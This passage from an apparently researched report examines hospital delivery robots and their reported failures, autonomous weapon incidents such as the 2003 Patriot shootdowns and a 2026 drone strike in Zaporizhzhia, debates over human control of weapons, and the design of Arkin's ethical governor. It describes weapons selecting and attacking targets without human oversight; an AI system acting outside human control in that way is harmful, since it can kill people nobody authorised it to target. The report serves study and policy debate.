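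Atalia Lapkin, an intensive care nurse at Good Samaritan, told Proof News that Moxi got lost in corridors and could not identify which lift to take. It eventually needed a human handler. She and her colleagues did not give it blood samples, because a sample that reached the laboratory too late would have to be redrawn, delaying care for patients in critical condition. An anonymous nurse at Tacoma General said Moxi followed a colleague into a lift and wedged her into a corner, where she was stuck until the robot reached its floor. Another nurse said they mostly used Moxi to send candy to other floors.

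Andrea Thomaz, Diligent's chief executive, replied that MultiCare was an important early partner that helped the company improve how Moxi uses lifts. She said that working in busy human environments is one of the hardest problems in robotics. Nurses had pointed out that their hospitals already had pneumatic tubes for sending small items between floors. Thomaz answered that Moxi carries bulkier loads and can make several stops.

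These accounts call for some caution. The robots arrived during contract negotiations in which nurses were asking for more staff, so some nurses had reason to resent them however well they worked. The lift story is secondhand, and its source asked for anonymity because she feared retaliation. But management's explanation fits what the nurses said. An email at Tacoma General described use of the robots as "not extensive", and a spokesman said the cost did not match that level of use. Other hospitals may have done better. Proof News contacted 14 that had deployed Moxi. Five confirmed they still used it, and the other nine did not reply.

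Independent evidence is scarce. In the editorial *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) state that no peer-reviewed publication shows that TUG or Moxi is useful or effective. The editorial relies partly on *A systematic review of collaborative robots for nurses* (Babalola, Gaston and colleagues, 2024), which covers studies published since 2018 and shares an author with the editorial. The claim is too strong for TUG, because older studies exist. Georgadarellis and colleagues cite one from 2011 in which TUG shortened the time from checking a medication to delivering it. Ohneberg and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study, in an intensive care unit, and add that nurses took on extra tasks and that breakdowns caused delays. The editorial also reports that nurses on Reddit were very negative about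 Moxi and neutral about TUG, but the Moxi sample was only 19 users, and people who post about a workplace robot are probably not typical of those who work with one.

### Measured effects on staff

*When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) reports a seven-month field study of a delivery robot used together with a communication app on a nuclear medicine ward. The study found no direct effect on how far nurses walked or how stressed they were. Nurses who made more walks reported more interruption and stress, so reducing walks was a sensible aim, even though the robot did not achieve it.

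One reason may be the work of looking after the robot. The review *Retaining Healthcare Workers* describes a study by Huang and colleagues in which nurses who spent more time and energy keeping robots running also felt more time pressure. The association was weak (β = 0.16), and causation could partly run the other way, since nurses who are already rushed are more likely to notice the time a robot takes. The review also describes a study by Chang and colleagues, which found higher job satisfaction among nurses who felt that robots let them concentrate on nursing. The two findings are compatible, because a robot that frees up time when it works can still add to nurses' work when it needs help.

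Georgadarellis and colleagues observed nursing staff in a large New England hospital for 53 hours and identified 78 barriers to using robots there. They saw few robots in use, so these are mostly barriers a future robot would face, such as patients who vary widely in mobility, language and understanding. They conclude that robots are currently best suited to background work.

### Why an interruption can harm a patient

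Interruptions by a robot can affect patient safety as well as staff comfort. Matsumoto, Ghosh and Jamshad (2023) report in *Robot, Uninterrupted* that emergency department staff are interrupted as often as once every six minutes, and that these interruptions raise the risk of errors and preventable harm to patients. A nurse preparing an injection has to keep the drug, the dose and the patient in mind, and may resume at the wrong step or forget one after an interruption.

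Siwek and Świetlicka also cite research that links interruptions of nurses on wards to errors in giving medication. Some of that link may come from workload, because a hectic shift produces more interruptions and more mistakes. Nobody seems to have counted the errors that follow a robot's announcement. An untimely announcement is still a clinical hazard, even if most cause no error.

Rules for robots should allow urgent interruptions, since a nurse needs to know at once when blood for a bleeding patient has arrived. Robots can also save staff from interruptions. A nurse from Moxi's early trials in Texas told VentureBeat, in *What Moxi the robot is learning from nurses in Texas*, that the robot put water by the beds before medication rounds, so nurses did not have to leave a patient to fetch it.

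Some interruptions occur because a dispatcher sends a robot to people who have no time for it. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated this using 33,079 real transport requests from a German university hospital, with two robots and assumed times for loading, handover and cleaning. A dispatch rule designed to minimise lateness started 46% of its robot trips when no transport worker was free, compared with 18% when trips were chosen at random. Lateness counted four times as much for urgent specimens, which favoured sending a robot when all the workers were busy, even though it would then need help from one of them.

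In the simulation, allowing a robot to set out only if idle workers could help it halved the calls to staff. It also reduced lateness, mostly because fewer robots went out. "Do not ask busy people for help" is a norm, and a few lines of scheduling software were enough to apply it. The software needs data on who is busy, which is easier to get for porters with logged jobs than for a nurse who has just picked up the phone. Deliveries by people alone had the lowest average lateness, so the best way to avoid the interruptions may sometimes be to send no robot.

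### Which failures norms could have prevented

The reported failures differ in how much a norm-aware robot could have done about them.

| What staff reported | Would a norm have helped? | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| TUG announced itself to someone on the phone | Yes | Waiting, or sending a silent message, unless the load is urgent |
| TUG kept going where staff stand aside for patients | Yes | Giving way to patients |
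| Moxi wedged a nurse into a lift corner | Probably | Staying out of a lift if someone inside would be trapped |
| Robots stood still in corridors | Partly | Clear hallways, and a rule about where to wait |
| TUGs hit computers and glass doors | No | Better sensing |
| Moxi got lost and could not choose a lift | No | Better navigation |
| Nurses did not trust Moxi with blood samples | No | A record of arriving on time |
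| Moxi cost too much for the use it got | No | A lower price, or more suitable errands |

The lift incident shows most clearly what norms could add to ordinary safety features. Moxi may never have touched the nurse, and a distance sensor may have detected no problem. To avoid trapping her, the robot would have needed to recognise that she might want to get out first and that it was in her way.

A robot that knows a norm may still fail to follow it. The Danish hospital and the robots' developers marked robot lanes on the floor at hallway junctions, and staff expected the robots to keep to them. The robots left the lanes to avoid trucks, cyclists, pedestrians and objects people had put down. They failed to act on the norm, which is one of the five steps in preventing a harm, and a better understanding of the rule would not have removed the obstacles.

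Most of the reasons people gave for dropping Moxi at MultiCare were about navigation, cost and low use. Awareness of norms would not help a robot deliver blood samples if it could not find the laboratory. Many other problems lie in how the hospital organises its work, such as who has to load the robot and who benefits from it. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of robots in hospitals and found organisational matters at the core of most barriers. TUG's reception in the medical units is better evidence that norms matter, because its untimely announcements were part of what staff objected to. But somebody would have had to load even a politer robot. Researchers have since simulated robots that choose routes by taking into account acuity, meaning how ill patients are and how urgently they need treatment.

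Critics of delivery robots also worry that one might roll past a patient in distress. Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, told Proof News that nurses notice signs of trouble as they pass, such as a gasp or an alarming number on a monitor, and that robots cannot. None of the field studies reports such an event, but it might be hard to detect, because a robot that does not recognise distress leaves no record of having passed it. It is also unclear whether patients are worse off overall, since a nurse spared the errand may be at another patient's bedside and notice trouble there.

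### Injuries to patients

None of these field studies, reviews and news reports records an injury to a patient from a delivery robot. The closest is the report of TUG's collisions, which lists patients among the people the robot may have hit but mentions no injuries. Small risks are hard to detect from a few interviews. If someone had checked all of Moxi's 1.25 million tasks and found no injuries, the true rate would probably be below about 2.4 per million, but the company's figure only counts completed tasks and doesn't show whether anyone was hurt during them. Hospital incident files would be a better place to look. Regulators' databases might miss such injuries, since a robot that carries linen may not count as a medical device.

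Delayed treatment is even harder to trace to a robot. If a robot delivers a blood sample late, the patient can be hurt, but the hospital may record only a slow test result. At Good Samaritan, Lapkin and her colleagues avoided this risk by not using Moxi to carry blood samples.

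## Autonomous weapons in use: incidents and the demand for human control

Weapons that use software to identify targets have killed people, and official inquiries into some of those deaths are far more detailed than anything published about delivery robots. The best inquiries concern friendly fire, because armies closely investigate deaths on their own side. Deaths of enemies and civilians are less well documented.

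### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles to intercept them. During the invasion of Iraq, it was deployed to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

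*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, and the board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq actually had. Patriot then sent an automatic query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but it got no reply, most likely because the transponder had lost power without any warning to the aircrew. The radar screen displayed the Tornado as a missile heading straight for the battery, and the Patriot crew fired.

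The crew decided to fire after the software classified the object. They had about a minute, and according to the aviation magazine FlightGlobal, they were monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. According to the board, if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also lists the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the crew had no direct link to headquarters because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

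US Central Command found that the crew who downed the Tornado jet had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement, and it found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. Two batteries had reported an incoming Iraqi missile, and a command centre ordered one of them to launch status, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Investigators did not explain in their public summary why the batteries misidentified the jet, so this case is less well understood than the Tornado's.

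The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns and found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,500, it would produce about nine false alarms, as many as there were real missiles, and an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong half the time.

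Operators were also out of practice at telling aircraft apart. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that some of the skills needed to track the wider air picture had weakened because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years.

The first of the five steps in preventing a harm failed because neither the software nor the crew recognised that the object on the screen had people in it. The crew then applied the right norm to an object they had misidentified. The last step, handing over to a person, formally took place, but that person had a minute to decide, based on the same mistaken symbol.

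### South Africa, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 14 during an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground. A computer can aim guns of this type, and some early press reports called the gun a robot cannon and suggested a software fault. The South African military's inquiry blamed a mechanical failure.

If the inquiry was right, the failure came at the fourth step, acting on a decision, because the gun no longer moved as its operators wanted. On that account, the gun made no decision, and no human or machine misjudged who the soldiers were or whether it was permissible to shoot them. The deaths and injuries are well established, but the case is weak evidence about autonomy, even though people often cite it as an early killing by a robot.

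### Libya, 2020

The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya reported in March 2021 on fighting the previous year, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones and autonomous weapons hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, and said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator.

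The panel described what the weapon could do and said that forces had used it, but did not identify any particular death or show that the autonomous mode was on during any attack. Many news reports nonetheless took this as the first time a machine had chosen to kill a person. The manufacturer, STM, has said that the drone attacks only when an operator orders it to.

So it is impossible to say which step failed, or whether any did. Retreating soldiers are lawful targets unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A drone attacking them without a data link would have to recognise both conditions itself, and the panel gave no evidence that the Kargu-2 could.

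### Zaporizhzhia, 2026

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators said that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, where it chose its exact target, most likely the propane tanks, on its own. The drone did not reach the tanks because, according to The Insider, it failed to get around a building.

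Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence that the drone was autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna, and none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting radio signals. The drone contained a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Its memory was not encrypted, so investigators could examine stored terrain images, as well as code that they said showed which kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack.

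The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio. It does not show that the drone chose a target, because older drones that fly to stored coordinates don't need a pilot either. The claim that it chose one rests mainly on the code, which only the Ukrainian side has described, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but apparently not of the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own.

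Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Earlier, OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) claimed that another Russian model had attacked groups of people, including at markets. But this is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, which is much weaker evidence than a forensic examination.

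The drone's training reportedly covered propane tanks, and no account mentions any attempt to make it notice bystanders, so the first step was probably missing from the design. But the people who sent the drone had already chosen a petrol station in a city. Local air defence officials say Russia has been aiming these test drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and at military recruitment centres.

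### Whether norms in the weapon would have helped

Arkin's ethical governor, the best-known design for putting norms into a weapon, checks a proposed attack against the law of war and the rules of engagement. Such a module in the Patriot battery would have received the report that an anti-radiation missile was approaching. Firing at such a missile in self-defence was permitted, so the module would have allowed the shot. The law of war would not have helped the Tornado's crew either, because it protects civilians and those out of the fight, not friendly pilots. An Australian Army article on The Cove concludes from the Tornado incident that "automatic systems will work within the parameters given to them".

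A norm for handling uncertainty might have helped more. The module could have required stronger evidence before firing when many friendly aircraft were nearby, or suggested switching off the radar, which can throw an anti-radiation missile off course. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have got the battery's crew killed, and switching off the radar would have exposed the troops the battery was protecting. Arkin's point that a machine has no right of self-defence does not apply to a crewed battery.

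The British board recommended closer coordination between planning and operations staff over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the board's work, added a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Any of these measures might have saved the Tornado without requiring a weapon to reason about norms.

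Norms would have been even less useful at Lohatlha. If a gun moves in a way that its controls did not command, a module that checks commands cannot stop it. A physical stop that keeps the barrel within a safe arc, or a separate switch that prevents firing outside that arc, could work whatever caused the fault.

A norm module might have prevented the Zaporizhzhia deaths if it had blocked an attack on a civilian petrol station with people nearby. But this would have defeated the purpose of the mission, so the planners would have had no reason to install it. The case for norm-aware weapons applies to armies that want to obey the law and sometimes fail. Many armies fit that description, but some of the worst harm comes from attackers who do not want to obey the law.

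None of this shows that norms in weapons are useless, since inquiries examine attacks that went wrong and would not cover attacks that a norm module had prevented. But in the two Patriot cases, better identification or a better-informed operator would have been a more direct remedy.

### How far autonomy had spread by late 2026

Simple autonomous weapons have long existed. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde points out in Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026) that a landmine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. A newer kind of weapon can adapt to its surroundings and search for a target nobody chose in advance.

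In Ukraine, both sides widely use AI for the last stretch of an attack. After a human pilot picks the target, the software locks on and completes the dive even if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot does not decide whether to continue in the final seconds. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* describes one such drone, the Bumblebee, from a venture backed by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, as well as add-on modules that Ukrainian startups sell for cheap drones.

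Drones that choose their own targets were still mostly experimental. Ukraine said Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said Ukraine was running its own tests in Crimea, where Meduza knew of no reported deaths. An article from June is titled *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), so Zaporizhzhia may not have been the first time a drone chose its own target and killed someone.

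A Ukrainian general called Russia's MS001 drone a "digital predator" that identifies targets and ranks them by priority, according to TechSpot. The wreckage of one contained a radio modem for sending data and communicating with other drones, but the hardware alone does not show whether a person was watching.

ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) notes that, as of August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield. By November, AFP was reporting, in an article carried by Gulf News, that such weapons were not yet in widespread use but that analysts had noted them in Russia's invasion of Ukraine and in US attacks on Iran. The accounts probably differ more because of their definitions and standards of proof than because of anything that happened between August and November.

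AI that recommends targets to people is already much more common. Jean-Marc Rickli, of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told AFP that US forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in Iran in 2026. That is one every 86 seconds. Many people share the work, so we can't tell from this figure how long anyone spent on each target, but the pace explains why de Roucy-Rochegonde asks whether operators are using their own judgement or simply approving the machine's recommendations. Such systems fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person approves the strike, but the crew's approval did not prevent the Patriot strike on the Tornado.

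### Limiting the weapon and keeping people in control

The main alternative to putting norms inside the machine is to restrict which weapons armies may use and where, and to leave the judgement to people. The most prominent advocate of this approach is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. With the UN, it wants a treaty prohibiting two kinds of autonomous weapon, which Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes as those whose effects the operator cannot predict and those that target human beings. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC has since 2021 proposed limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons may operate, and their use where civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise these weapons and be able to switch them off.

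These rules require much less of the machine than machine ethics does. A weapon that can attack only ships, over open sea, for ten minutes hardly needs to recognise a farmer or a surrendering soldier, because it is unlikely to encounter one. Its commander can apply distinction and proportionality before launch, when there is time to think.

The ban on targeting people would cover a drone hunting retreating soldiers, as in the Libyan report. The Zaporizhzhia drone, which targeted propane tanks, would instead fall under the limit on use near civilians. Patriot targets missiles and aircraft, and people supervised it, so it might have complied with most of the proposal and still destroyed the Tornado. Human control would have helped in that case only if the crew had also had more time, better information and a reason to doubt what the screen showed. The Defense Science Board recommended more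 operator involvement and said this would require new software, displays and training.

Human control also has military disadvantages. The enemy can jam a radio link, and Kramer reports that drone pilots in Ukraine have become prime targets. A massed missile attack can leave no time for a person to approve each shot. Some experts also made a humanitarian argument to Kramer that armies should have to put AI in their weapons, because an artillery shell cannot detect what it is about to hit. This argument is strongest for software that can only call off an attack that a person has ordered. It is weaker for software that chooses the target, because that software can also introduce errors that would not occur with a shell fired at fixed coordinates.

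US policy is more permissive than the Red Cross proposal. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack are exempt from the review, and Patriot seems to fit that description. In November 2026, AFP still gave "appropriate levels" of judgment as the American position.

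France, by contrast, rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, of the French defence ministry's AI agency, told AFP that the meaning of this phrase varies with the system and the operation. Both policies rely on the word "appropriate", which lets the same rule apply to a missile battery and a scout drone but makes it hard for an outsider to say when an army has broken the rule.

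### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts had produced a draft text by August 2026. The ICRC (2026) said in a working paper that the draft reflected areas of agreement among states, but that a treaty would need several more elements. Campaigners hoped that the convention's Review Conference, held only every five years, would open formal negotiations.

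Early on 21 November, delegates at a UN arms conference gave the expert group on autonomous weapons two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an "instrument", but they put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push. Jurist attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, attributes it to Russia.

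The two governments gave different reasons. The United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections, argued that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons, and cited its earlier position that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) had reported in August that both governments considered existing law sufficient. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed with automated targeting in mind.

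The opponents are right that some cases don't need a new treaty. Deliberately attacking a civilian petrol station is already illegal, whether a pilot or a program chooses the target. But existing law lacks a rule about the weapon itself. A state can now build a drone that cannot recognise surrender, and other states must mostly wait to see how it is used before they can object. A ban on weapons that target people would make it an offence to field one, so it would apply before the weapon was used. It would also avoid part of Sparrow's problem of whom to blame, because an identifiable official would be responsible for the decision to field the weapon.

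Checking compliance would be difficult. A drone that locks on to a target its pilot has picked and one that picks its own may carry the same camera and cheap computer and differ only in software. An inspector who found the first kind could not be sure that its software would stay the same. This is a reason to expect violations, but states have accepted other weapons treaties that are hard to verify.

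The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later its president, Spoljaric (2026), told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control. Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty and would probably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too.

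### Who sets a military model's norms

If armies use general AI models in weapons, someone has to decide what the models will refuse to do. In 2026, this question led to a legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restriction. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web gives this account in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

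Part of Anthropic's case was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Tests could in principle confirm or refute this claim, and it could stop being true as models improve. The objection to mass surveillance does not depend on reliability, since a model that worked perfectly would make the surveillance more effective.

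The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court accepted this argument by two votes to one and upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

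Governments and their suppliers both have reasonable concerns. A commander cannot rely on a weapon if a company's policy might stop it from carrying out an order, particularly if the company can change that policy in an update. Voters also cannot remove a supplier's board as they can a government. However, the supplier may know best where its model fails, and people do not usually see a manufacturer as a threat to its customer when it declines to certify its product for a dangerous use.

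The dispute also points to a problem with norm-aware weapons, which is that whoever can edit their norms can also delete them. An army must be able to edit the norms because rules of engagement change from one mission to the next. Engineers could lock a core set taken from the law of war and leave the rest editable, but the army would then have to trust whoever could unlock the core. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ASIMOV to develop ways of measuring how well autonomous systems follow ethical norms. Such measurements could show whether a weapon follows its norms, but governments, courts and suppliers would still have to settle who writes the norms.

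## A weapon prototype that withholds fire: the ethical governor

The ethical governor, which blocks actions that break a norm, was first designed for weapons. Arkin wanted to test his idea that machines could behave better in battle than soldiers do. The US Army Research Office gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM's *Ethical Robots*. By 2009 he, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan had a prototype running in a simulator. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), describes the larger system as an artificial "conscience". The governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within safe limits.

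### How the governor decides

The simulated aircraft has an ordinary controller that steers it, finds targets and proposes what to do about them. The governor sits between this controller and the weapons. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, write the proposed action as ρ and require that no lethal ρ belong to the set of unethical lethal actions. If one does, the governor replaces it with the null action ø (not firing) or an acceptable alternative. When this happened in the prototype, the aircraft continued its mission.

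The governor's evidence for judging an action is a set of true-or-false statements, for example that the target is inside a kill zone (an area where commanders have authorised attacks) or close to a medical facility. One part of the software derives these statements from sensor readings, maps and mission orders, and rebuilds the whole set each time the controller proposes an action.

The governor then tests these statements against its norms, which the designers call constraints. Each constraint is a record with seven fields: its type, its origin, whether it is active on this mission, a short description, a full description, a class that helps the software sort it, and a logical form. One published example reads roughly as follows:

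- Type: prohibition
- Origin: laws of war
- Active: yes
- Short description: cultural proximity prohibition
- Full description: do not attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science
- Logical form: TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means identified with enough certainty as an enemy. The prohibition blocks fire when both statements are true. The full description covers only the property itself, but the logical form rules out attacking an enemy near it, so translating the norm into logic made it stricter. Somebody also had to decide what distance counts as near.

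Prohibitions come from both the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The software stores the law in long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the orders for each mission in short-term memory.

Before the governor considers any attack, people must have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there must be a military need. It then goes through these steps:

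1. If the software has not identified the target with enough certainty, hold fire.
2. If any prohibition applies, hold fire, report which one and replan. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, tell friendly forces to take a prisoner.
3. If no obligation applies, hold fire.
4. Search for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with acceptable harm to civilians. If there is none, hold fire.
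5. Otherwise, permit the attack.

In symbols, the weapon may fire only if

D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ A

where D means that the target is identified, each F is a prohibition, each O is an obligation, and A means that an acceptable way to attack exists. A single prohibition is enough to block fire, and legal permission is not enough to allow it, because the mission must also require the attack. When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the human commander and the software that plans the mission.

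This design favours holding fire, but only when the evidence is complete. If a hospital is missing from the map, the system has no statement that a hospital is there, so the prohibition that should protect it presumably never applies.

### A convoy near a hospital

In one test, an unmanned aircraft finds an enemy convoy inside a kill zone. A hospital stands to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a taxi is parked to the south. The aircraft carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The designers invented these figures for attacks on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

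| Weapon | Chance of success | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun (not carried in this test) | 2% | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

They also ranked the military necessity of targets from 1 to 5. The governor allows no harm to civilians or their property at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The convoy is at level 2.

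The convoy is an identified enemy, so the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged" applies, and no prohibition protects it. The governor starts its search with the most effective weapon, the bomb. It rejects release positions from which the blast would damage the hospital, because that is prohibited. It also rejects positions from which the blast would damage the apartment building, because a target of this priority does not justify so much harm. It then finds a position that spares both buildings, and it permits the attack from there, although the people in the taxi may die.

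The law of war allows some civilian harm, so a possible death in the taxi does not mean that the governor malfunctioned. But the published procedure moves to a less destructive weapon only if it finds no acceptable way to use the bomb, so it never compares the bomb's best result with the missile's. A Hellfire missile might have spared the taxi, but with a much smaller chance of stopping the convoy. By the designers' figures, the bomb can also hurt people four times as far away as it can damage buildings, so people in an undamaged apartment building may still be hurt.

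The other test that the team's papers describe in detail is based on a real event. In September 2006, the Associated Press reported that the US military had declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In the simulation, the controller proposes to attack enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. This matches the human soldiers' decision, which is reassuring but does not show that the governor improves on it.

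Arkin's 2009 book contains more scenarios. The two scenarios in the papers show that the governor's logic runs and can both block and permit fire. But the simulator supplied the enemy's identity and the hospital's position, so the tests did not cover noticing who is affected, the first of the five steps in preventing a harm. They also did not measure how often the governor would make mistakes or compare it with human pilots facing the same targets.

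### A running total of guilt

The governor acts before an attack, and a companion module, the ethical adaptor, acts afterwards. The adaptor keeps a number that represents guilt and can only rise during a mission. After each attack, the robot compares the damage with its prediction and raises the number if the damage was worse. Criticism from human operators can also raise it. Each class of weapon switches off when the number passes that class's threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons.

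In the test that Arkin and colleagues describe, an unmanned rotorcraft drops a bomb, expecting no harm to civilians. It kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The adaptor calculates

0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The four terms stand for friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond what the target justified, and excess damage to buildings. 0 × ∞ counts as zero, and the factor of 0.75 is for a mission of medium importance. The total is high enough to switch off the bombs, so the aircraft attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles. That attack also kills civilians unexpectedly, which raises the total to the maximum of 100. Every weapon then switches off until an operator overrides the adaptor or people review the mission.

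The team calls these numbers arbitrary placeholders, but they illustrate a choice any designer would have to make. The two deaths add 1.5 points, and the failure to predict them adds 37.5. The same mistake counts half as much on a high-importance mission as on a low-importance one. A single friendly casualty, by contrast, disarms the aircraft at once.

The computer scientist Noel Sharkey compares this mechanism to a thermostat and thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name than "guilt". Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the robot feels nothing. The adaptor is sensible because a weapon whose estimate of harm was just wrong is likely to be wrong again. Its weakness is that it reacts only after civilians have died. In the test, it disarmed the aircraft only after two such attacks.

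### Signing for the mission

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes another module, a responsibility advisor that takes the operator through five steps before a mission. The operator logs in with a military ID and the date of their last training, chooses a mission, accepts each obligation to use force, accepts any prohibitions that have changed since the training, and types their name to take responsibility. During these steps, the advisor displays news reports of similar cases.

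The operator can also override the governor. One person can stop an attack without explaining why. Two people are needed to permit an attack that the governor has blocked. They must first read which norms they may be breaking, and the system then reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and his co-authors suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only by not firing.

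In the published test of the advisor, one experimenter played an untrained user in two scenarios, and the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Later experiments would have to show whether real operators would then obey the law more often. A commander in a hurry might accept the displayed rules without reading them, as people routinely do with terms and conditions.

The module is Arkin's answer to Sparrow's argument that nobody could justly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. It makes it easy to find out who authorised a mission, but it helps less if the weapon then does something that person could not have foreseen, which is the case that worried Sparrow.

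### The assumption about identifying targets

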